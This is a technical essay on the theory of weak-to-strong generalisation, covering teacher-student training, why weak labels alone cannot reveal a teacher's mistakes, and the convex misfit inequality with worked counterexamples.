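# Which assumptions are necessary for provable weak-to-strong improvement

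## Weak-to-strong training and three meanings of a necessary assumption

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a model learns a task from the predictions of a less capable model and becomes more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named the effect in the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People steer today's language models by rating their behaviour, which works only while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad, and nobody can reliably rate a million lines of intricate code. To study this problem, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and trained a much larger model on its answers. The larger model was more accurate than its supervisor in almost every setting they tried.

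The result needs an explanation because this kind of training penalises the larger model whenever it departs from the smaller model's answers, even when those answers are wrong. Theorists have since proved several theorems in which the larger model must outperform the smaller one. Each theorem makes assumptions about, for example, the geometry of the data, the functions the larger model can represent, or when training stops. These assumptions vary so much between theorems that they can hardly all be necessary.

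### Two rounds of training

The weaker model is the *teacher* and the stronger one the *student*. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the teacher on examples with true labels.
2. Run the teacher on fresh inputs and record its predictions. These are the *weak labels*, or pseudolabels, and some of them are wrong.
3. Train the student on the fresh inputs and their weak labels. The student never sees a true label.
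4. Score both models against the truth on new inputs.

The inputs in step 2 have to be fresh because a teacher may have memorised the answers to its own training examples, in which case its predictions on them would leak true labels to the student.

Researchers define a "strong" student differently. Burns and colleagues measure strength by pretraining compute, and their models span seven orders of magnitude of it. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, measure it by the number of randomly generated features in a small network. For Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student is strong if its internal representation of the data is good, and they found that a less expressive model can have the better representation when training samples are scarce. A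 theorem that assumes the student has an advantage therefore has to state what that advantage is.

Burns and colleagues also train a copy of the student on true labels, as a ceiling, and report what fraction of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student closes. For example, if the teacher scored 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the student would have closed half the gap. Most of the theorems concern a simpler quantity, the *gain*, which is the teacher's error on the true labels minus the student's. Here the gain would be 10 percentage points. A student can have a small positive gain and still do far worse than it would have if trained on true labels.

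### Errors and function classes

Write y for the true answer, T for the teacher's function and S for the student's. For tasks with a numerical answer, Charikar and colleagues use *squared error*, the average over random inputs x of the squared difference between two functions:

d(f, g) = E[(f(x) − g(x))²]

For classification tasks, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses *classification error*, the probability that two functions give a random input different labels. Either formula can compare any two functions, so d(T, y) is the teacher's error, d(S, y) is the student's error, and d(S, T) is the *misfit*, or how much the student still disagrees with the teacher after training. The gain is d(T, y) − d(S, y).

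Whether the student improves on the teacher can depend on the measure of error. Suppose the correct output for an input is 1, the teacher outputs 0.1 and the student outputs 0.4. The squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.36, but with a cut-off at 0.5 both models still put the input in the wrong category, so a theorem about squared error does not automatically carry over to accuracy.

In two-category classification, each disagreement between student and teacher either corrects a teacher mistake or introduces a new one. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 30 of 100 inputs and the student disagrees with it on 15. If the student corrects 12 mistakes and introduces 3, its accuracy is 9 points higher than the teacher's; if it corrects 3 and introduces 12, its accuracy is 9 points lower. The misfit, or rate of disagreement, is 15% in both cases. Gain therefore requires disagreement (Burns and colleagues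 note that a student that fully agreed with its supervisor would be exactly as accurate), but the amount of disagreement doesn't determine whether the student gains or loses without further assumptions, such as those behind Charikar and colleagues' inequality between gain and misfit.

Theorems also differ in how much data the student gets. In *population* training, the student minimises its error over the entire distribution of inputs, as if it had unlimited weak labels. In *finite-sample* training, it minimises its average error over n examples. Charikar and colleagues prove a result of each kind. Their finite-sample guarantee has extra error terms that shrink like the fourth root of 1/n, so cutting them tenfold takes ten thousand times as many labels. Population training removes every effect that depends on a shortage of data, and in some theorems that shortage produces the gain.

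A *function class* is the set of functions that training could return. For a linear model, it contains every weighted sum of the input features. For a neural network, it depends on which weights training may change. One option is to freeze a pretrained network and train only a final layer, the *head*, on its activations. If the head is linear, the class consists of weighted sums of those activations. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so the features change too, and the class becomes much larger and harder to describe. Charikar and colleagues analyse a head on a fixed representation, and Medvedev and colleagues study networks with a fixed random bottom layer and a trained top layer. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, remark that most of the theory is limited to abstract frameworks or linear and random-feature models; they analyse a student network that learns its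 features by gradient descent. Most of the theorems therefore describe a simpler student than the fine-tuned ones in Burns and colleagues' main experiments, which prompted the theorems.

### Why an unrestricted student copies its teacher

Suppose the student's function class contains the teacher's function, the weak labels are unlimited and cover every kind of input in the test, and training finds the best possible fit to those labels. The lowest possible misfit is then zero, so S and T agree on every input, except perhaps on a set with probability zero. The student reproduces all of the teacher's mistakes, and the gain is zero.

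Burns and colleagues expected this outcome from infinite data, and Medvedev and colleagues make the same point about a more expressive student that trains without early stopping. Lang and colleagues give an example showing that the student need not be large. Their teacher labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only weighs individual words can fit these labels perfectly, and learn nothing more, by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. A linear head on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns sentences into vectors, does improve on the rule. Copying depends on whether the student's class contains the teacher's function, and even a modest class may contain a crude teacher.

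In linear regression, the student can copy the teacher exactly after finitely many labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a teacher and a student that each learn p coefficients. The student sees m weakly labelled inputs and picks the smallest coefficients that fit them all. Each weak label gives one linear equation in the coefficients, so once m reaches p, the only solution is the teacher's coefficients and the student does not improve on the teacher.

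A small invented example shows what changes below that point. Let p = 2, let both input directions have variance 1, and let the true coefficients be (1, 0). The teacher has learned (1, 0.5), so its squared error is 0.25. With two weakly labelled inputs in different directions, the student also learns (1, 0.5). With one input along the first coordinate, the smallest solution that fits the label is (1, 0), which matches the true coefficients and gives a gain of 0.25. With one input along the second coordinate, the student learns (0, 0.5), for an error of 1.25 and a gain of −1. Averaged over every direction the single input could take, the student's error is 0.625, which is worse than the teacher's. Having too few labels to copy the teacher therefore makes a gain possible but doesn't guarantee one. Zeinalpour and Najafi find more generally that when all input directions have equal variance,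 a shortage of labels produces no gain unless the student is also penalized for large coefficients. Their positive results rely on unequal variances.

There is evidence of the same ceiling in language models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students of various sizes on teachers' next-word predictions. In the relevant comparison, each student was trained on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens (word fragments). Students larger than their teachers sometimes beat them, but only with a limited amount of data. With enough tokens, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. They offer the copying argument as the reason, but acknowledge that it determines only the behaviour at the extremes and doesn't explain the gain in between. Their students learned language from scratch from the teacher's full probabilities, whereas Burns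 and colleagues fine-tuned models that already had extensive pretraining, so copying probably doesn't set in at the same token counts in both settings.

The argument implies the one requirement that holds across all these settings. If a student gains, then its class lacks the teacher's function, its weak labels were limited in number or coverage, or its training stopped short of the best fit (a penalty on large coefficients has the same effect). Any one of these conditions meets the requirement, so the argument doesn't show that any particular one is necessary, and none of them guarantees a gain.

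### What "necessary" can mean

A rainless day with a dry pavement shows that the condition in "if it rains, the pavement gets wet" can't simply be dropped, because the pavement doesn't get wet every day. But it doesn't show that only rain wets pavements, since a street-cleaning lorry can wet them too. Refuting "the pavement is wet only if it has rained" requires a wet pavement on a day without rain.

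The same confusion is easy to make with theorems. Suppose a theorem states that the student gains if assumptions A and B hold, and someone constructs a case with B but without A in which the student fails to gain. That case corresponds to the dry pavement. It shows that A is *not removable from the theorem*, meaning that the conclusion can fail if we drop A and keep the other assumptions. Other students might still gain without A.

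An assumption is *required for gain* if, within a stated setting, every case with positive gain satisfies it. Establishing this takes a proof that covers the whole setting, since failures alone are not enough, and a single student that gains without the assumption refutes it. For example, in Zeinalpour and Najafi's regression setting, every gain needs m < p, because at m ≥ p the student reproduces the teacher exactly. Their proof no longer applies if the regression includes a penalty on large coefficients, because the student then differs from the teacher even when m ≥ p.

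An assumption is *replaceable* if someone has proved gain without it. For example, several theorems assume that the student has greater capacity than its teacher, but Zeinalpour and Najafi prove gain when both have the same function class and the same training rule, with no early stopping or penalty. A capacity advantage may still be essential to a particular theorem that assumes it, so an assumption can be both replaceable and not removable. It cannot be both replaceable and required within one setting.

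A conclusion can also hold when its proof fails without an assumption. Most of these theorems give upper bounds on the student's error, and without an assumption a bound may become too loose to prove improvement. Lang and colleagues work through an earlier bound of this sort for their film-review rule. If the rule errs on 10% of the reviews it labels, that bound only guarantees that the student errs on at most 36% of them. The bound therefore allows a student worse than the rule, but the SentenceBERT student does better. Showing that an assumption can't be removed requires an example of a student that fails to improve without it.

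Most of the theorems on weak-to-strong gain draw on one or more of these conditions:

- **A convex function class:** the student's class contains every weighted average of any two of its members.
- **Differing features:** the student represents the data differently from the teacher.
- **Benign overfitting**, the subject of *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting*: the student fits every weak label, wrong ones included, and still predicts well on new inputs.
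- **Early stopping or regularisation:** training ends, or a penalty intervenes, before the student fully fits the weak labels.
- **A good enough teacher:** the teacher's error stays within some limit; Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, relate the two models' errors.
- **A latent concept:** the student already represents the target before it sees any weak label.
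- **Linear decodability:** a weighted sum of the student's internal features gives the target, exactly or nearly.

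## Why the teacher's labels alone cannot reveal its mistakes

The teacher's wrong labels look the same as its right ones, so a student needs some other way to find the teacher's mistakes if it is to correct more mistakes than it introduces.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Take an invented example with ten inputs, numbered 1 to 10, which a teacher labels positive or negative. The student can only learn a cut-off: every input up to some number is negative and every input above it is positive. No cut-off reproduces the teacher's labels. The closest one falls between 5 and 6 and disagrees with the teacher twice. Here are the labels alongside three possible truths:

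| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | − | − | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | + |
| Student | − | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + | + |
| Truth in world A | − | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + | + |
| Truth in world B | − | − | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | + |
| Truth in world C | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | − |

In world A, the true labels follow a simple cut-off, and the teacher mislabels inputs 3 and 8. The student learns the cut-off and corrects both errors, so its accuracy is 20 percentage points higher than the teacher's. In world B, all ten of the teacher's labels are correct, including those on 3 and 8. The student sees the same labels and learns the same cut-off, but it is now wrong on 3 and 8, so its accuracy is 20 points lower than the teacher's.

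This argument does not depend on cut-offs. Any training procedure that uses only inputs and weak labels gets the same data in both worlds, so it returns the same function S (or, if it involves chance, the same distribution over functions). A gain in world A requires S to differ from T. In world B the teacher's error is zero, so the student's error equals its misfit d(S, T), and the gain is −d(S, T), which is negative when S differs from T. Every student that improves on its teacher in world A therefore does worse than the teacher in world B, so a theorem that guarantees a gain must rule out world B by assumption.

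People usually know that a weak teacher makes mistakes, which may be enough to rule out world B. But even knowing how many mistakes it makes doesn't reveal which labels are wrong. In world C the teacher is 80% accurate, just as in world A, but its errors are on inputs 1 and 10. The student keeps those two errors and makes two more on inputs 3 and 8, so it is wrong on four inputs out of ten. To favour world A over world C, we need some reason to expect a cut-off, and the labels don't provide one.

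### Averaging over every possible set of mistakes

A student could still gain in most worlds while losing in a few. To check this, suppose the task has two classes, the teacher is wrong on a fraction e of the inputs (below one half), and every placement of those errors is equally likely. The student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction d of the inputs. The labels give no hint of where the errors are, so on average the teacher is wrong on a fraction e of the inputs where they disagree. The student is right on those and wrong on the other disagreements. Where the two models agree, the student inherits the teacher's error rate. Its expected error is

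(1 − d)e + d(1 − e) = e + d(1 − 2e)

Suppose a teacher mislabels a fraction e of examples in a binary task, and a student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction d of examples chosen at random. The student's expected error is e(1 − d) + (1 − e)d. With e = 0.2 and d = 0.1, this is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, worse than the teacher's 0.2. The expected error can also be written as e + (1 − 2e)d. Because 1 − 2e is positive here, every disagreement raises the expected error, and the best student copies the teacher exactly (d = 0).

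The teacher's two errors can fall on 45 different pairs among the ten inputs. A student that changes two labels fixes both errors in one of these cases, has the same error as the teacher in 16 and does worse in 28. Having more classes raises the expected error, because a student that rejects a wrong label may pick another wrong one. With ten classes and wrong labels spread evenly among them, the expected error in the example rises from 0.26 to about 0.28.

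Squared error gives the same verdict. Expanding the square gives

d(S, y) = d(T, y) + d(S, T) + 2E[(S(x) − T(x))(T(x) − y(x))]

If the teacher's error at each input averages to zero over the possible truths, the last term is zero on average, and the student's expected error is the teacher's error plus the misfit. The student improves on the teacher only if the last term is negative and larger in magnitude than the misfit, which requires moving away from the teacher toward the truth.

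The formula resembles the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory, which show that no learning rule beats another on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible true labelings. Here, copying the weak labels does best because they are right more often than not. Some earlier theory assumes that once the weak label is known, the input gives no further information about the true label. Lang and colleagues similarly note that under this assumption, training a classifier on the weak labels would gain nothing.

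Real errors need not fall at random. Let e be the teacher's error rate, d the fraction of inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and p the fraction of those disagreements that fall on teacher errors. The student's error is then e + d(1 − 2p), which is lower than the teacher's only if p exceeds one half. If the student disagrees at random, p = e. So when the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, the student's disagreements must fall on teacher errors at more than two and a half times the chance rate. The labels don't contain the information needed to do this, so it has to come from the student's inductive bias, meaning everything besides the labels that determines what it learns.

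### Why random noise is not a counterexample

Averaging often removes much of the noise in labels. Suppose the true label is constant throughout a small neighbourhood and each observed label there has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. A majority vote among five neighbours fails only if at least three are wrong, which happens about 5.8% of the time. The vote is more accurate than the individual labels even though their errors are random, as they are in the no-gain formula.

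For the vote, the truth is smooth and random errors make the labels irregular, so smoothing the labels recovers the truth. In the formula, the labels are fixed and the truth differs from them by random errors. The truth may then be irregular, and smoothing destroys correct labels. Someone who only has the labels can't tell which case applies. Voting works because we assumed that neighbours share a true label. If every possible labelling is instead equally likely to be the truth, random noise gives the formula again, and copying the labels is optimal.

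Statisticians study this difficulty as a problem of *identifiability*, which asks whether only one truth is compatible with the observed data. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) gives two different distributions of inputs and true labels that produce identical observed labels when the noise rate can depend on both. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that ambiguity remains even if the noise depends only on the true class. Suppose 40% of the labels in one region are positive and all the labels elsewhere are negative. Every input in the region may be positive, with the labeller missing 60% of positives, or only 40% may be positive, with the labeller making no errors. The best classifier labels the region positive in the first case and negative in the second.

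*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) proposes solving this problem by collecting at least 2C − 1 noisy labels per input for a task with C classes, or three labels for two classes. This doesn't help with a single weak teacher. Lang and colleagues point out that a teacher model's label is a fixed function of the input, with no outside process corrupting it. Asking the teacher again returns the same label, and sampling more of its answers at random only gives a more precise estimate of its own probabilities.

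Averaging the labels of neighbouring examples also fails if the teacher gives them all the same wrong label. A student can therefore learn much more from one teacher than from another that is equally accurate, which is why some experiments on language models vary the pattern of errors while holding accuracy fixed. The weak labels alone can't show which pattern the errors follow. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) notes that assumptions about noise are hard to verify from noisy data alone.

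### What can supply the missing information

A restricted function class is one source of information beyond the teacher's labels. The cut-off student improves on the teacher in world A because the true function is a cut-off and the teacher's function isn't. A restriction that excludes both the teacher's function and the true one can make the student worse.

Penalties work in a similar way without excluding any function outright. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that in ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients, a student can make up for a teacher with too small a penalty. When different coefficients carry different penalties, a student whose penalties suit the target better can also outperform its teacher. But the penalties apply regardless of which coefficients the true function uses, so a student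 with badly chosen penalties would suppress the wrong ones.

The order in which a student learns patterns can also help. Oh and colleagues analyse a student that, given abundant data, corrects wrong labels early in training, when it has learned the true signal but not yet the teacher's mistakes. It may then get worse if training continues. If the mistakes were easier to learn than the signal, the student would learn them first, and the order would hurt it.

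Pre-training is different because it gives a language model evidence about the world, from a large amount of text, that doesn't come from its teacher. In Moniri and Hassani's third case, the student learns easy features of the task from the teacher and already has harder ones, which the teacher cannot capture, from its broader pre-training. The two-worlds argument still applies, because the pre-trained student is the same in both worlds. But if pre-training has given it features that fit the real task and not the teacher's quirks, world A is more likely.

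Some of these biases remove one kind of teacher error and leave another. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses high-dimensional linear regression and finds that the student can filter out the teacher's noise in directions where the teacher's estimates vary widely. It also finds that the student can't fill the teacher's blind spots, which are the parts of the target that the teacher has no way to represent, and may even discard things it could have learned in order to match the teacher there. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) warn that a strong model can become confidently wrong on examples in such blind spots.

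Unlabelled inputs show where the data lie, but they are informative about the labels only if we assume that members of a cluster tend to share a label. Suppose inputs 1 to 5 form one cluster and inputs 6 to 10 another. A student that takes a majority vote of the teacher's labels within each cluster recovers the truth in world A, even if it could have represented any labelling. World B has the same clusters, but there the vote is wrong on inputs 3 and 8.

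Adding more inputs does not always help either, since the regression student of Zeinalpour and Najafi ends up copying its teacher. They also find that with too few weakly labelled inputs, the student lacks the signal it needs to improve.

### Arguments about the student's prior

In discussions of language models, the student's inductive bias is usually called its *prior*, meaning how strongly it favours each possible function before it sees any weak labels. Burns and colleagues proposed informally that a strong model should already represent the task well, so the weak supervisor only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". According to EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, the weak labels favour the teacher's heuristics over the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth.

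If the student can represent the teacher exactly, a finite prior in favour of the truth only delays copying. Suppose the student considers only two explanations of the labels, the truth with 20% random errors and the teacher's exact function, and starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the truth. Each correct label multiplies those odds by 0.8 and each wrong one by 0.2. If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, about 28 labels bring the odds to even, and after that the student favours copying.

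A November 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, discusses students that can't reproduce their teacher's mistakes. It compares them to a reader who considers only grammatical sentences and so doesn't learn the typos in a textbook. The post adds that a larger model doesn't automatically contain a smaller one's behaviour, and gives the example of a teacher that mixes two hypotheses about a coin, that it always lands heads and that it always lands tails. A commenter objected that such a teacher would produce only heads or only tails in any one run, so it was unfair to expect the student to imitate a mixture. The author replied that training data consist of many independent samples, which do mix the two, and gave a new example. If 90% of a teacher's samples are aligned (they show the intended behaviour) and 10% are not, a student that can represent only consistent behaviour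 learns the aligned kind because it fits the samples best.

This explains a gain when the minority behaviour is a mistake. If that behaviour is correct in one case in ten, the same student gets those cases wrong. The post also predicts that the student will go back to copying the teacher as the gap between the models grows, or if the student's pre-training data contain a lot of text from the teacher. It argues that a prior that comes from pre-training limits the student to roughly the best behaviour in that data.

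Commenters on the original 2023 paper had raised a related worry that, if only the student's biases correct a teacher's systematic mistakes, a student will do worse as it gets better at learning how the teacher generalises. One suggested that the student predict the truth and the teacher's label separately, so that it could learn, for example, that flattery raises a human's rating without improving the answer. That could work, but it requires prior knowledge of how teachers err, which the labels don't supply.

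EleutherAI tested whether relying more on the student's prior increases its gain over the teacher. They trained Llama 3 8B on labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B, and it outperformed its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. They then relabelled the training data with the student's own predictions and trained a fresh copy on it, but two rounds of this didn't consistently help. They also tried predicting each label from the most similar examples in the student's internal activations. This did poorly on many datasets, and on most of them averaging over more than 50 neighbours made it worse. EleutherAI note that endless relabelling would probably lead the student to the function its prior most favours, whether or not that function had anything to do with the task. Their results are consistent with a useful but imperfect prior, but they come from one pair of models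 and don't show how larger students would behave.

A developer could respond by supervising the prior itself. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a forum proposal based on work with Paul Christiano at OpenAI, would have people supervise how a model applies what it has learned to new questions. The aim is to get the answers a human would give after learning from all the same data. The proposal presents this as a research programme with serious open questions, not a working algorithm.

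Testing the student is more direct, but the test can't rely on the teacher. EleutherAI used scores on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training. Those scores would be the same in worlds A and B, and EleutherAI needed true labels to learn whether the student had improved. It concludes that for models that surpass their human supervisors, someone would have to check the generalisation against a signal more reliable than ordinary human judgement.

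## Convex function classes and the misfit inequality

A restricted function class can supply information that weak labels lack, as long as the class contains the true function but can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes. For tasks with numerical answers, Charikar and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the student's gain over the teacher is at least as large as the misfit between the two models. A developer with both models can measure the misfit without true labels, so the theorem would let them estimate an improvement they can't observe.

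### The theorem and its proof

Write V for the set of all functions the student can return. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Convexity:** V contains every weighted average of any two of its members.
- **Realizability:** the true function y belongs to V.
- **Exact minimisation:** the student S is the member of V with the smallest squared distance d(S, T) from the teacher, measured over the entire distribution of inputs.

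It then follows that

d(S, y) ≤ d(T, y) − d(S, T)

or, in words, that the gain is at least the misfit. The teacher can be any function at all.

Linear heads on frozen features form a convex class, because the average of two weighted sums of the same features is another weighted sum of them. Full fine-tuning generally doesn't give a convex class, because the average of two neural networks' outputs is usually a function that no single network of the same size computes.

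Each function can be pictured as a point, with d as the squared distance between points. V is then a region with no gaps or dents, the truth lies inside it, and the teacher may lie outside. Training takes the student to the point of V nearest the teacher. In the triangle formed by teacher, student and truth, suppose the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees. The student could then move a little toward the truth and end up closer to the teacher, so it wouldn't have been the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality.

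The algebra shows which assumption does what. Writing T − y as a step from the teacher to the student and another from the student to the truth, and then expanding the square, gives

gain = d(S, T) + 2E[(y − S)(S − T)]

This identity holds for any three functions, whether or not anyone trained them. The misfit is never negative, so only the last term, the *cross term*, can turn the gain into a loss. The assumptions serve to keep it from being negative:

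1. By realizability, y is in V. By convexity, so is every point S + t(y − S) on the line from the student to the truth, for t between 0 and 1.
2. By exact minimisation, none of these points is closer to the teacher than S is. Expanding their distance from the teacher gives 2tE[(y − S)(S − T)] + t²d(S, y) ≥ 0.
3. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves E[(y − S)(S − T)] ≥ 0.

For a linear head with unrestricted weights, the student could also have moved directly away from the truth without leaving V. The same argument then shows that the cross term can't be positive either, so it is zero and the gain equals the misfit exactly. Consistent with this, Charikar and colleagues trained linear heads on 100 tasks with synthetic data and found that the gain was "more or less exactly" the misfit.

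Realizability also explains how the theorem avoids the two-worlds argument. If the truth is in V, so is a perfect teacher like the one in world B, and the student copies it exactly.

### Removing convexity

A counterexample is easy to draw for a task with only two inputs. Each function is a point in the plane whose coordinates are its outputs on the two inputs, and the error is the squared distance between points. (If the inputs are equally likely, this is twice the average squared error, so the comparisons are unaffected.) Let the truth be (0, 0). One student can return any point on the segment from (0, 0) to (3, 0), and another can return only the two endpoints. Both classes contain the truth, but only the segment is convex.

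| Student's class | Teacher | Student | Teacher's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | (1.6, 1) | (1.6, 0) | 3.56 | 2.56 | 1 | 1 |
| Two endpoints | (1.6, 1) | (3, 0) | 3.56 | 9 | 2.96 | −5.44 |
| Segment | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two endpoints | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two endpoints | (2.9, 1) | (3, 0) | 9.41 | 9 | 1.01 | 0.41 |

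With the teacher at (1.6, 1), the two-point student can choose either the truth, at squared distance 3.56 from the teacher, or (3, 0), at 2.96. It picks (3, 0), which has a squared error of 9, compared with the teacher's 3.56. Realizability and exact minimisation both hold here, so the theorem fails without convexity.

Convexity is not required for gain, however. With the teacher at (1, 1), the two-point student recovers the truth and gains twice as much as the student with the convex class. Because the class has a gap, the student is exactly right if the teacher falls on the truth's side of the midpoint and far off if it doesn't. With the teacher at (2.9, 1), the student gains 0.41, which is less than its misfit of 1.01, so the misfit inequality fails. The student still improves because a gain only requires any negative cross term to be smaller in magnitude than the misfit.

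The proof only needs the line segment from the student to the truth to stay in V, so it also works for some classes that aren't convex. Suppose V consists of the two coordinate axes, which cross at the truth. V isn't convex, because the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which lies on neither axis. But the segment from any member to the truth stays in V, and a teacher at (1.6, 1) still produces a gain of 1 from a misfit of 1.

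Charikar and colleagues made three non-convex classes by adding a nonlinear function (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid) after the linear head, and the gain still closely tracked the misfit in all three. These classes bend smoothly and have no gap like the one between (0, 0) and (3, 0), which may be why the lack of convexity mattered so little. The tests used only synthetic tasks and one pair of small networks, so they don't show how far the pattern extends.

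### When the class contains the teacher

Suppose V is the entire plane. It is convex and contains the truth, so the theorem applies, but it also contains the teacher. The student therefore copies the teacher, and the inequality guarantees only that the gain is at least zero. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, emphasise this limitation for their more general version of the inequality. Convexity keeps the student from doing worse than the teacher, but the guaranteed improvement comes entirely from the student's inability to fully imitate the teacher.

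Enlarging the function class makes realizability more plausible, but it also makes it easier for the student to fit the teacher's mistakes, which reduces the misfit. The theorem does not imply that the misfit will be large. For a linear head, the misfit depends on how much of the teacher's error is a weighted sum of the student's features.

A student whose class contains the teacher can still improve on the teacher because weak labels are scarce, as Zeinalpour and Najafi's regression student does. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, so it doesn't cover this kind of improvement.

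### When the truth lies outside the class

Without realizability, the point in the student's class nearest to the teacher may be further from the truth than the teacher is. For example, if the truth is (0, 1), the student's class is the horizontal axis, and the teacher is (0.5, 1), then the student learns (0.5, 0). The student's squared error is 1.25 and the teacher's is 0.25, so the gain is −1 even though the misfit is 1. The class is convex and the minimisation is exact, so the theorem also needs realizability.

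The identity shows how much approximation error the student can tolerate. Let b be the function in V closest to the truth and let ε = d(b, y) be its error. Split y − S in the cross term into (y − b) + (b − S). Since b belongs to V, the proof above applies to it, and the part with b − S is non-negative. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product, limits the damage from the other part, leaving

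gain ≥ misfit − 2√(ε × misfit)

The student therefore gains whenever its misfit is more than four times its approximation error ε. In the example, both are 1, and the student's error is 1 higher than the teacher's, exactly as the formula gives. If the teacher is at (0.5, 3) instead, the misfit is 9, the student's error is still 1.25, and the teacher's error is 4.25. The gain is 3, which also matches the formula exactly. Realizability is therefore not required for gain. Weak labels alone are not enough to check the condition, because ε measures error against the truth.

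Charikar and colleagues showed the opposite extreme by swapping their models, so that the network with the better representation became the teacher. Its labels were then nearly correct, so the student's error exceeded the teacher's by roughly the misfit. The graphs of gain against misfit were mirror images of the original ones. The same reversal happened without a swap when scarce data (five tasks with 250 examples each instead of ten with 2,000) gave the smaller network the better representation.

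On Mulgund and Pabbaraju's real text and image datasets, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, and even students trained on true labels had substantial error, so realizability didn't hold. They then scored both models against the predictions of the best student trained on true labels, instead of the true labels. This makes the target realizable by construction, and the gain followed the misfit more closely. The result supports the theory's account of the discrepancy, though developers care about performance on the true labels, which is a harder test.

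### Limited labels and inexact training

Charikar and colleagues' second theorem drops both realizability and unlimited labels. The student minimises its average squared error on n weakly labelled examples, and all the functions have bounded outputs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

d(S, y) ≤ d(T, y) − d(S, T) + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼)

C measures the complexity of the student's class, and O(·) hides constants. The √ε term comes from applying the first theorem to the best function in the class and then accounting for that function's distance from the true function.

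With n examples, the student's distance from the teacher exceeds the smallest possible by order 1/√n. By convexity, the student's squared distance from the exact minimiser is then also of order 1/√n. The bound on the student's error depends on the unsquared distance, which gives the slow fourth-root rate, (1/n)^(1/4).

These extra terms can be larger than the misfit, in which case the theorem allows the student to be worse than its teacher. They were evidently large in some of Charikar and colleagues' molecular experiments, which trained linear heads on a transformer's frozen representation of molecules to predict physical properties such as solubility. If the extra terms were negligible, the student's error would be at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. For one teacher on the solubility dataset ESOL, that difference was −0.89, but a squared error cannot be negative. The student's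 actual error was 1.39.

The same quantity still helped in choosing among eight teachers. On two of the three molecular datasets, the teacher with the lowest value produced the student with the lowest error. On the third, FreeSolv, that teacher's student had an error of about 5.0, while another student had 3.8. Choosing this way requires some true labels to measure the teacher's error.

The assumption of exact minimisation can't be dropped, even with unlimited labels. Suppose the student class is the segment from (0, 0) to (3, 0), the target is (0, 0) and the teacher is at (1.6, 1). A student that stopped at (2.5, 0) would have a squared error of 6.25, worse than the teacher's 3.56. Imperfect training can also help, depending on where it starts. A student that started at (0, 0) and stopped halfway to the minimiser, at (0.8, 0), would have an error of 0.64, compared with 2.56 at the minimiser.

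### Classification and the direction of the loss

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each category, and developers usually train it with *cross-entropy*, which penalises low probabilities on the labelled category. Cross-entropy is closely related to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For predicted probabilities p and q, this is

KL(p, q) = E[Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)]

where the sum runs over categories and E averages over inputs. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, but KL(p, q) and KL(q, p) generally differ. Training a student with cross-entropy on the teacher's probabilities amounts to minimising the *forward* divergence KL(T, S). Minimising KL(S, T) instead uses the *reverse* divergence.

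The misfit inequality carries over to the reverse divergence. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju proved this independently. If the class is convex and contains the truth, and the student minimises KL(S, T) exactly, then

KL(y, S) ≤ KL(y, T) − KL(S, T)

The proof has the same shape as before. For any three predictors,

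KL(y, T) − KL(y, S) = KL(S, T) + E[Σ (yᵢ − Sᵢ) log(Sᵢ/Tᵢ)]

The last term is the rate at which KL(S, T) changes as the student starts to move toward the truth. If the student is at the minimum, this rate can't be negative. The term equals this rate only when the student is trained with the reverse divergence, so this proof fails for the forward divergence.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove the inequality for a wider family of losses, the *Bregman divergences*. Each one starts from a strictly convex function ψ and measures how far ψ at one point lies above the tangent drawn at another:

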